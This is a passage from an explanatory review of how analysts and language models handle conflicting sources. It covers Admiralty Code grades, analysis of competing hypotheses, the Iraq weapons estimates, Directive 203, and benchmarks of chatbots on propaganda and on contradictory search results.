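The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. Some thought a "possibly true" report had a 0.40 chance of being true, and others thought it had a 0.80 chance. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" covered the same range. They agreed much more on how to rank the combined grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains. These results may make the code look better than it is, because 49 officers attended both sessions and Samet excluded 12 of them for giving incoherent answers.

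Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, describe another check by Samet, who compared each officer's choices between reports with the probabilities that officer had given them. In a third of cases, the officer had given the chosen report a lower or equal probability to the rejected one. The ties are not really mistakes, since officers had to choose one report even if they thought both were equally likely.

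Samet suggested replacing the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. This would avoid the trouble with words, but it would remove the distinction between a report that contradicts the file and one that can't be compared with anything. Samet left F and 6 out of his own numerical tasks because no number could represent them.

### Are mismatched grades harder to use?

Analysts might struggle to interpret a report's grade when its letter and numeral conflict. David Mandel and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing analysts the same grades twice and comparing their estimates of how likely the information was to be accurate. The estimates changed more for mismatched grades, such as A5 and E1, than for matching ones.

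Kelly and colleagues, including Mandel, suspected that the scoring rule had produced this result. The rule tended to give lower error scores to estimates near 0 or 100, and matching grades such as A1 and E5 tend to lead to such estimates.

They ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British analysts, 62% of whom knew the scales, and then with 175 members of the public. Each person judged six grades: A1, E5, A5, E1 and two partly matched ones, either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. For each grade, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate and informative the information would be and how likely they would be to use it, then answered the same questions again later in the session. A new scoring rule normalised the change between the two answers in two ways and kept the larger result.

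Analysts and members of the public were both most consistent on partly matched grades. The analysts were least consistent on fully matching grades, the opposite of the 2023 result. The public was more consistent on partly matched grades than on mismatched ones, but the difference between partly matched and fully matching grades was not statistically significant.

But Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule mildly penalises extreme ratings, so it could have lowered the results for A1 and E5, which the old rule had raised. A fairer comparison uses grades that should all attract middling ratings, such as the matched grade C3 and the mismatched grades A5 and E1. When the researchers applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, and just 52 people took part.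 Mismatched grades may be slightly harder to use consistently, but the evidence is inconclusive.

In the study, the wording of the question also affected which grade people favoured. Analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be *accurate* than A5 information, but they rated A5 information as more *trustworthy*. For the other mismatched pairs, neither the letter nor the numeral clearly had more influence on their accuracy ratings. This differs from Samet's results, perhaps because his captains were judging reports of an attack, whereas these analysts saw only the grades. Accuracy ratings consistently predicted whether people would use the information, but trustworthiness ratings did not.

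### Why people dislike sources that disagree

People also react to disagreement when nobody has graded the sources. Suppose two doctors both say a treatment has a 25% to 75% chance of working. Now suppose instead that one says 25% and the other says 75%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the doctors agree on a vague estimate in the first case and give precise estimates that conflict in the second.

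*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred sources that agreed on something vague to sources that conflicted, even when the sources were equally believable and the messages equally informative. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, however, their preferences split almost evenly.

A contradiction is evidence about the sources' accuracy, so it is reasonable, up to a point, to trust conflicting sources less. At least one of the two doctors who give precise figures must be wrong, while the two vague ones could both be right. But preferring the vague pair could do harm if it encourages experts to hide a real disagreement behind a wide range.

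Later experiments suggest that this aversion depends on how people encounter the conflict. In *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) designed lotteries with prizes of $5 to $120. The chance of winning was either a vague range, such as 25% to 75%, or two conflicting figures, such as 25% and 75%. Participants could choose between one of these lotteries and a certain $5, or between a vague lottery and a conflicting one.

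*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people treated conflicting and vague information alike when the alternative was a small certain payment, but overwhelmingly preferred a vague lottery to an equivalent conflicting one when they had to choose between the two. A reader who sees only one summary of the evidence is closer to the first situation, so openly stating that the sources disagree may not put that reader off.

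Baillon et al. (2012) found that people gave extra weight to sources that expressed certainty. A source could therefore gain influence in a disagreement by sounding sure, regardless of its record.

People can also see conflict where there is little or none. Smithson, in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, asked 395 adults to compare pairs of estimates. They perceived conflict even when one range lay inside the other and both had the same midpoint, as with 40–60% and 30–70%, although both ranges can be right. Human judgments are therefore an imperfect standard for judging whether a model has flagged a real contradiction.

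### Do language models grade sources sensibly?

Chatbots that search the web also have to weigh sources, usually without grades. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence that they do this fairly well. NPR, an American broadcaster, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

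Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answered all 30 questions in July 2026. An answer counted as a debunking only if it met three conditions:

- It opened with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false assumption directly.
- It accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point.
- It reached the right conclusion.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, but overall they still debunked the stories more than half the time.

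Some answers assessed sources much as a human grader would. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that no publicly audited data supported them. The first point concerns source reliability and the second information credibility.

But every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. To find out whether chatbots weigh sources well, the test would also have needed true stories, including some from state media. The chatbots may also have found an existing fact-check and repeated its verdict, which is useful to the reader but requires less judgment than comparing two ungraded reports. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained helpful context.

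A chatbot can also misidentify a source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never reported it. Even perfect information about *Le Point*'s accuracy would not have helped, because Meta AI was relying on the reputation of the wrong source. It did warn that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

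Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or better sources may have been scarce for the stories it got wrong. NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse.

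Lin and Blachez found a similar pattern across languages in a July 2026 NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. They tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. In response to ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The chatbots did worse on claims about Taiwan (35%) than on claims about the West (20%), perhaps because fewer international outlets cover Taiwanese news. The audit lists some old models, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, so current ones may do better.

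NewsGuard attributes the language gap to the sources available in Mandarin, but training could also contribute. Lin and Blachez cite a *Nature* study of a widely used training dataset, which found that almost a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions substantially overlapped with state-coordinated phrasing. A chatbot might therefore be biased towards the state's version before it searches.

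Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures were about balance or sourcing.

The Taiwanese petition also shows how hard it can be to tell whether sources are independent. In NewsGuard's audit, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for the petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it said that millions had signed and cited China's state news agency, Xinhua. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the same story. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of fake news sites that a French government agency traced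 to employees of Chinese state media. Someone who counted these as three separate sources might grade the claim 1, "confirmed by other sources". Under the Admiralty Code, that grade requires certainty that the reports are independent, and state outlets that repeat the same story don't provide it.

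## How do intelligence analysts weigh rival explanations and report dissent?

A grade such as B2 describes one report, but analysts also have to decide which explanation best fits all their reports, including those that conflict. The best-known method for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed it, and American and British intelligence handbooks recommend it.

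Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, wanted to change how analysts usually work. They tend to pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. Often it does, but much of the same evidence would support other answers equally well. His chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. Keep any that are merely unproven.
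2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and note anything that should be there if a hypothesis were true but is missing.
3. Build a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
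5. Read down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and explain why the rejected ones failed.
8. Say which future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

This matrix applies the method to a ship that docked on a disputed day:

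| Evidence | Docked Monday | Docked Wednesday | Anchored offshore Monday, docked Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port reports that it arrived on Monday | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The shipping agent reports that it arrived on Wednesday | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A dated photograph shows its berth empty on Tuesday | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A shopkeeper saw the crew in town on Friday | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
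| **Inconsistent items** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

The shopkeeper's sighting has no *diagnosticity*, which is how much evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The photograph is diagnostic, so in step 6 the analyst would check its date. If the date is wrong, Monday and Wednesday are again equally well supported.

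The third column shows why it helps to list hypotheses first. Someone who began by asking whether the port or the agent was wrong might never have considered that both were right.

Analysts using the method also consider why evidence might be missing. In 1998 US agencies reported no indication that India would test a nuclear weapon in the near term, and India then tested one. Heuer argues that the agencies confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should not have expected to see any.

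### Why evidence against a hypothesis counts most

Heuer argues that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may also fit its rivals, but that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. He also thinks people naturally give too much weight to evidence that supports their existing view, so concentrating on the evidence against it helps correct the bias.

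By Bayes' rule, this is right when a hypothesis makes the evidence impossible. When the evidence is only more likely under one hypothesis than another, the analyst also has to count how strongly it supports each. Suppose four independent observations each have a probability of 0.9 if the ship docked on Monday and 0.6 if it docked on Wednesday. All four are consistent with both days, so a count of inconsistencies ignores them. But if the two days were equally likely beforehand, the four observations together make Monday about five times as likely as Wednesday (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

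Counting inconsistencies also favours hypotheses flexible enough to fit any evidence. The hypothesis that the ship anchored offshore scores zero whether ships do this every week or once a decade. The hypothesis that an enemy is deceiving the analyst is even harder to contradict, since a good deception would leave little trace.

Heuer anticipated some of this. He calls the count a rough ranking, says the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision, and allows analysts to fill the cells with probabilities instead. Probabilities would deal with the four observations, but the matrix would still not account for how common each hypothesis is to begin with.

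### The four tribes

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to receive a half-day of training in ACH and use it, while the other half received no ACH training.

Both groups worked on the same puzzle, in which a man captured at random in an invented region belongs to one of four tribes. The analysts knew 12 things about him, such as that he used social media and did not practise a religion. They also knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate) and the percentage of its members with each characteristic.

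| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if base rates are ignored | Inconsistent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | 7 |

The correct probabilities come from Bayes' rule, treating the 12 items of evidence as independent. The evidence alone slightly favors the Acanda over the Conda, but the region has six times as many Conda, so the man is much more likely to be Conda than Acanda. An analyst who ignores base rates will choose the Acanda and have an 8% chance of being right, compared with 46% for the Conda. The Acanda and the Conda are the two hostile tribes in the puzzle, so the same analyst would also put the chance that the man is hostile at 69% instead of 54%.

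The last column counts an item as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half of the tribe's members match the man on that item. This is only one way to apply ACH, but it shows how much information the count loses. Three tribes tie for first place, and the Dengo, who are the second most likely, come last. Giving double weight to the items that only 10% of a tribe would match leaves the same three-way tie.

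Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would pick the Conda 25% of the time. Only three trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 untrained ones, probably because no step in ACH calls for them. Twenty of the trained analysts ended with at least two tribes tied.

Training did change some habits in the way Heuer intended. Twenty trained analysts considered diagnosticity, compared with eight untrained ones, and 15 tested the sensitivity of their conclusion, compared with one. But only five of the trained analysts relied on inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen counted evidence for and against, which departs from ACH but loses less information. Their employers may not follow ACH exactly either. A UK Defence Intelligence handbook that describes the method tells analysts to score how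 likely each item would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit, because the difference in accuracy was about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 27 points. The untrained analysts also received part of the method, since they were told to consider every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic items and explain why they rejected the alternatives. The puzzle listed all four tribes, so the experiment could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss.

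### Correction, averaging and the case for the defence

A 2020 study by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with ways of improving judgments after people have made them. One is to correct probabilities that don't add up to 1. If someone gives three rival hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2, the simplest correction divides each by 1.2 to give about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Another is to average several people's judgments. Correction and averaging produced large gains in accuracy, while ACH did not.

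Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, found that the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made participants' probabilities less coherent. Averages of those probabilities were more accurate before people used ACH than afterwards, and the gap widened as the averages included more people. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. An ACH matrix gives each report its own row, so a careless analyst will count a copied report twice.

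Defenders of the method can reply that these puzzles are unrealistic. Real analysts rarely receive exact percentages, and they have to judge whether their sources are telling the truth. Dhami and colleagues respond that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Their argument is reasonable for the arithmetic but weaker for generating hypotheses, which matters most in messy problems.

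Karvetski and Mandel partly addressed the objection. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was expressed in verbal probabilities such as "likely" and came from informants with Admiralty Code grades. ACH users' judgments were no more coherent than those of people without a method, and ACH users gave weight to evidence that favoured neither hypothesis. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. The participants were also members of the public choosing between two hypotheses the researchers had supplied.

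Heuer claims only that ACH improves the odds of reaching a correct answer and leaves a record of how the analyst reached a conclusion. Colleagues who disagree can use the matrix to find the exact cell on which they differ. The record could be valuable even if accuracy stayed the same, because it would show readers where the evidence conflicts. But it is useful only if it matches the conclusion, and nine of the 25 trained analysts in the tribes experiment reached a final answer that did not match their own matrix.

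Analysts also may not want to show the alternatives. Heuer notes that discussing them makes a report longer, that many analysts think it makes the argument less persuasive, and that they may fear a reader will seize on a rejected idea. For these reasons, an analyst who notices a conflict may still resolve it without telling the reader.

### Iraq's weapons: dissent on paper and doubts that never arrived

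In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. A Senate committee reported on the failure in July 2004, as did a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb in March 2005.

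Part of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose staff included leading centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, and that artillery rockets were a more likely use. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The tubes' dimensions matched those of a rocket Iraq already made, and the post-war evidence supported the rocket explanation.

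The matrix shows why this evidence was weaker than it looked. Iraq's efforts to get strong tubes were consistent with both explanations, so they had little diagnostic value. The tubes' match with the existing rocket had much more.

The estimate's main judgments noted the Energy Department's dissent about the tubes, and the State Department's bureau set out its own position at more length. The Energy Department still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A reader who saw only the agencies' conclusions would have counted a large majority and one dissenter, even though the specialists had rejected one of the majority's main pieces of evidence.

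An unclassified paper released to the public the same month said that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that some thought they were for conventional weapons. It did not name the agencies on either side, so readers could not tell that the "some" included the government's centrifuge experts. It also left out the Air Force's dissent from the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The Senate committee concluded that leaving out caveats and dissenting agencies had misled the public about what the intelligence agencies believed.

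The biological weapons case went wrong in a different way. Much of it came from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who made up his claims. Karvetski and Mandel recount that he described working as a chemical engineer in support of Iraq's biological weapons programme. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts depended on its accounts of what he said.

The Silberman–Robb commission found that nearly all the reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from an informant code-named Curveball. Another informant seemed to confirm his story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned in May 2002 that this second informant was a fabricator. Nobody linked the warning to his earlier report, and the intelligence estimate used that report. The commission also found that some CIA officers' serious doubts about Curveball never reached policymakers.

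So a careful reader of the classified estimate could see the dispute over the tubes, but nothing in it revealed the doubts about Curveball. The commission also criticised the daily intelligence briefs given to senior officials. The briefs' repetition gave the impression that many reports confirmed one another, when they came from few sources.

Recording dissent would not have been enough to prevent the error. The dissenters accepted parts of the mistaken case, and a reader can see an objection and still give it too little weight. But readers can't weigh an objection without knowing who disagrees, on what point, and with what expertise.

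### What Directive 203 requires

After the intelligence failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a 2004 law requiring intelligence agencies to follow proper analytic standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set out the rules in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary, the Director approved a revised version in January 2015 and revalidated it in June 2023. Later technical amendments cover matters such as annual training.

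The directive has nine standards for the content of a report. The ones that bear most directly on conflicting evidence are:

- **Source quality.** Analysts should describe what affects the credibility of their sources, such as access, motive, possible bias and the age of the information. They should also say which sources matter most to the main judgments.
- **Uncertainty.** Analysts should say how likely a judgment is to be true and how confident they are in the basis for it, and explain what causes the uncertainty. The directive ties words to numbers, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%.
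- **Alternatives.** Analysts should identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.
- **Argument.** Analysts should acknowledge significant information that contradicts their judgment as well as information that supports it.
- **Differences between agencies.** Analysts should bring significant disagreements to the reader's attention.

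A "roughly even chance" could reflect either missing or contradictory evidence, and a reader can tell which if analysts explain what their confidence rests on. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to prevent confusion.

These rules would have applied to both Iraqi disputes. A proper description of Curveball would have shown that the claim about mobile laboratories depended on one man whom American analysts could not question, provided that those who doubted him had shared their doubts with whoever wrote the description.

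### Can graders tell whether a report follows the rules?

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how ODNI checks whether reports meet analytic standards. Each year ODNI draws a random sample of reports. Two graders score each report from 0 to 3 on every standard except accuracy, which they leave out because it is so hard to determine. They then discuss their scores and agree on a result, which a third person reviews.

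Individual graders don't agree very well. After two hours of learning and practising with the scoring guide, 15 people with experience of marking essays applied most of the standards to 64 practice reports. Agreement between individual graders was 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Averaging the scores of two graders raised it to 0.50, averaging three raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. The graders were mostly postgraduate students or graduates in the humanities, and the reports dealt with invented problems, so experienced intelligence officers might do better or worse on real ones.

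ODNI's use of several graders is therefore sensible, although agreeing on a score after a discussion is not the same as averaging independent scores. Graders may also agree while judging the wrong thing. Riehle cites a warning that tired or bored graders might look only for superficial signs that a report follows the rules. They could, for example, give credit for a paragraph headed "alternatives" that nobody had thought hard about.

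Too much hedging can be as unhelpful as too little. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and counted 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as not yet proved incorrect. But it admitted wording some of its judgments so equivocally that they left a wide margin for error. Analysts who report that sources disagree help readers only if they also explain what the disagreement is about and which way the evidence leans.

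### Trials in language models

Researchers have begun to have language models use these techniques, with mixed results. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a model answer multiple-choice exam questions. Another copy then read their answers and chose a final one, either freely or by following a version of ACH. Across five models and three exams, average accuracy was 65.9% for a single copy, 66.0% when the last copy chose freely and 67.9% when it used ACH.

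The average does not show that GPT-4, the strongest model, did worse with ACH on the hardest exam. It scored 69.0% alone, 71.2% when it chose freely and 64.2% with ACH. All five models are now old, so newer ones may respond differently. The conflicts were also between proposed answers to an exam question, not between reports from different sources.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to use the method. When they rewarded it for following the steps, it scored 49.4% on the hardest exam, below the 52.5% it scored with an ordinary prompt. When a second stage of training gradually relaxed the steps, the score rose to 65.2%. Following a fixed procedure closely seems to have made the model worse at answering, much as ACH's scoring rule can discard useful information.

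Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used newer models and more realistic material. They took 988 cases from research papers, company accounts, accident reports and similar documents, and removed the conclusions. They then asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating, once without help and once with a library of 12 intelligence analysis techniques, including ACH, that the models could choose from. A model judge compared the results in pairs.

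The techniques raised the overall ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, though more than half of the changes were small. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without the techniques, improved the most, and its share of wins rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, declined the most, and its share fell from 72% to 57%.

The results look better for the kind of work the techniques were designed for. In finance, computer failures and accident investigations, where models could propose several hypotheses, 11 of the 15 models had a higher average rating with the techniques. In the three scientific fields, where models had to choose one hypothesis, 12 had a lower average rating. The type of task may matter more than the strength of the model, although the fields also differ in other ways.

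Neither trial shows whether ACH would reduce silent resolution, because neither measured whether the models' answers mentioned contradictory evidence. The trial by Zhong and colleagues also can't isolate the effect of ACH, because models could combine it with 11 other techniques. But when the researchers read some of the models' working notes, they found cases where a model had identified several plausible explanations and then left most of them out of its final answer. In those cases, the model skipped the seventh step of Heuer's method, which is to report the alternatives.

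## When should a model report a contradiction, and when should it settle it?

Intelligence analysts have to report significant information that contradicts their judgment, but they don't list every small discrepancy in their files. A model also has to decide which disagreements to mention, and the decision depends partly on why the sources disagree.

Cattan and colleagues built their study of search results around this idea. They sorted disagreements by cause and gave each cause an expected response, meant to approximate how a person would typically handle that kind of disagreement.

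| Cause | Example question | What the sources gave | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary answers | Who has the biggest airport? | King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, Atlanta by passengers | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Differing opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Benefits in a few small studies, but also advice against it | Explain that there is a debate and summarise each side neutrally |
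| Outdated facts | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | 258 as of May 2022, 279 as of March 2024 | Give the newest figure, and optionally mention the older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017, but 30 May 2017 in one source | Give the correct date and disregard the wrong source |

When the sources agree, the expected response is a plain answer with no expression of doubt.

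Under these rules, a model is sometimes right to settle a contradiction without reporting it. It may leave out an old figure for the space station, and it should ignore the wrong date for *Prison Break*.

But a model can follow the rules only if it can work out the cause of a contradiction. If the port reports that a ship docked on Monday and the agent reports Wednesday, the ship may have docked twice, or the two may disagree about whether anchoring offshore counts as docking. The agent may have copied an old schedule, or one of them may have made a typing error. If it was a typing error, the model should disregard the wrong report, but the file may not show which one is wrong.

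No category quite fits a factual contradiction that the evidence can't settle. The closest is "differing opinions and findings," which also covers questions historians haven't agreed on. Annotators could label a disagreement "Other" but never did, so the categories seem to work for ordinary web searches, though they may work less well for business or medical records.

### The CONFLICTS benchmark

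Cattan and colleagues tested models on 458 questions from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 search results per question. For each result, a model received the title, web address, snippet, publication date if available, and the most relevant passage of the page. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled the cause of any disagreement among the search results and then discussed where their labels differed, and a third expert reviewed the final labels. The annotators could also see an AI-generated answer for each search result, as an optional hint.

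The annotators found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary answers for 115, differing opinions or findings for 115, outdated facts for 62 and misinformation for five.

In the first task, models had to name the cause. Their accuracy ranged from 53% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Even the best model was wrong about a third of the time, which is a problem for any rule that depends on knowing the cause.

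In the second task, models had to answer the question. The researchers compared four prompts:

- **Ordinary:** the model received the question and search results.
- **Two steps:** the model named the cause, then wrote its answer in a separate step.
- **One step:** the model received the list of causes, then named the cause and answered in the same response.
- **Cause supplied:** the researchers told the model the correct cause.

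Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer followed the expected response. Its judgments matched human judgments 89% of the time on a sample of 100. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | Ordinary | Two steps | One step | Cause supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
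| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

Every model improved when asked to consider the conflict first. The average gain was 9 percentage points with two steps and about 7 with one (the paper's text gives 5.5 for one step, but its detailed results average 6.8). Supplying the cause added 24 points.

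Models went wrong more often in how they presented the disagreement than in finding the right answer. Of the 458 questions, 228 had a single correct answer, and models included it in 86% to 94% of their responses, whichever prompt they received.

The gain was also very uneven. Cattan and colleagues break down the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning:

| Type of question | Ordinary | Two steps | Cause supplied |
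|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated facts and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Differing opinions or findings | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With two steps, the model correctly handled about 43 more of the 115 questions about opinions or findings, but about six fewer of the 161 questions without a conflict. The other categories barely changed, so almost all of the benefit came from getting the model to describe debates.

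The researchers also read 40 of this model's failed answers. On matters of opinion, it presented only one view or strongly favoured one. On questions with no conflict or with outdated facts, it often hedged by expressing uncertainty or listing several possible answers. Simply training a model to mention disagreement more often would fix the one-sided answers but worsen the hedging.

The 24-point gain probably overstates how much better the answers became. The judge graded each answer by the rule for the cause of the contradiction, so telling a model the cause also told it roughly what kind of answer would pass. The researchers chose the expected responses themselves and did not test whether readers preferred them or made better decisions after reading them. All the models are also well behind current ones.

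### Why a model should settle conflicts

People who ask a question usually want an answer. Someone who needs a docking date to calculate a port fee gets little help from a list of what each source reported. Weighing the sources is part of what they asked the model to do, and a model that has read ten documents may be better placed to do that than a reader who hasn't read them.

If a model warned readers about every contradiction, many would probably also stop reading the warnings, including the important ones. Web searches return more than one answer to about a quarter of plain factual questions, so the warnings would be frequent, and some would be about harmless differences.

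Reporting a conflict can also create false balance by making a weak source look as good as a strong one. If the port is right 90% of the time and the agent 70% of the time, their conflicting reports make Monday about 79% likely. A reader who learns only that "sources disagree" may treat the two days as equally likely.

That mistake worsens the expected Brier score by (0.5 − 0.79)² ≈ 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for a reader who never hears of the agent's report. In this case, a bare report of the conflict misleads the reader more than silence does. Silence is worse when the sources are closer in reliability. If the port is right 90% of the time, that happens once the agent is right more than about 79% of the time. A reader who hears "probably Monday, about 79%" avoids both losses.

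### Why a model should report them

A model may lack the context to choose well between conflicting sources. The person asking might know that the port's clerk was away on Monday, or that under the shipping contract a vessel has "arrived" once it anchors offshore. They can use that knowledge only if the model reports both arrival dates.

Readers also can't check a choice they never see, and models can choose for bad reasons, such as the order, repetition or language of the claims.

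Errors can also spread to later steps. One agent might extract the docking date, another might use it to calculate a fee, and a third might add the fee to a customer's bill. The later agents would receive "Monday" with no sign that anyone disputed it. If a result depends on three such facts, each 79% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three are right is about 50%. Someone who thought each fact was 90% likely would estimate that chance at about 73%.

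A person who settles a conflict badly usually misleads only a few readers. A widely used model could make the same choice for everyone who asks the same question, so its mistakes would not cancel out.

### Settle the conflict, but say so

A middle position is that a model may settle a resolvable conflict but should say that it did and why. For the ship, it could answer, "Monday. The shipping agent's report gives Wednesday, but the port's records are usually more accurate." This gives the reader an answer without hiding the conflict, and avoids false balance by saying which source is stronger.

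In Cattan and colleagues' study, one answer that passed gave 279 visitors to the space station as of March 2024, then listed older figures with their dates. An answer that failed attributed 258 and "over 260" to different sources without explaining that 258 was out of date.

The position is harder to reconcile with their rule for misinformation. The failed answer about *Prison Break* gave 4 April as the premiere and 30 May as the release, as if both were true. The second date came from the end of the season, which another search result lists as 30 May. A model could have answered "4 April 2017" and added that one site had apparently confused the first episode with the last. The added note would help anyone who had seen the other date, although many readers would not need it.

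So the position needs a limit, and a reasonable one is to mention a contradiction only when the rejected answer, if true, would change what the reader does. The model can leave out the agent's report if the port fee is the same on both days, but should include it if the fee doubles on Wednesday. When the reader's plans are unclear, the model can mention a real contradiction in one short sentence, which takes little time to read.

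The reason a model gives may not be the real one. A model could choose Monday because the port's report came first, then justify the choice by the port's accuracy. The explanation is still useful, because the reader can check the port's record whatever caused the choice. But a fluent model can probably find a plausible reason for either side, so the explanation doesn't prove that the model weighed the sources fairly.

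If the evidence can't settle the conflict, the model should not pretend otherwise, but it can still give conditional answers. In Alice and Bob's tax case, the model could calculate the tax both ways and ask how the couple filed. This is more useful than a single figure or a refusal.

The rule also helps only with conflicts the model detects. A model that misses the agent's report cannot disclose that it rejected the report.

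### When software reads a single number

The middle position fails if the output can't include an explanation, as in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax test, where a model could return only a dollar amount or null.

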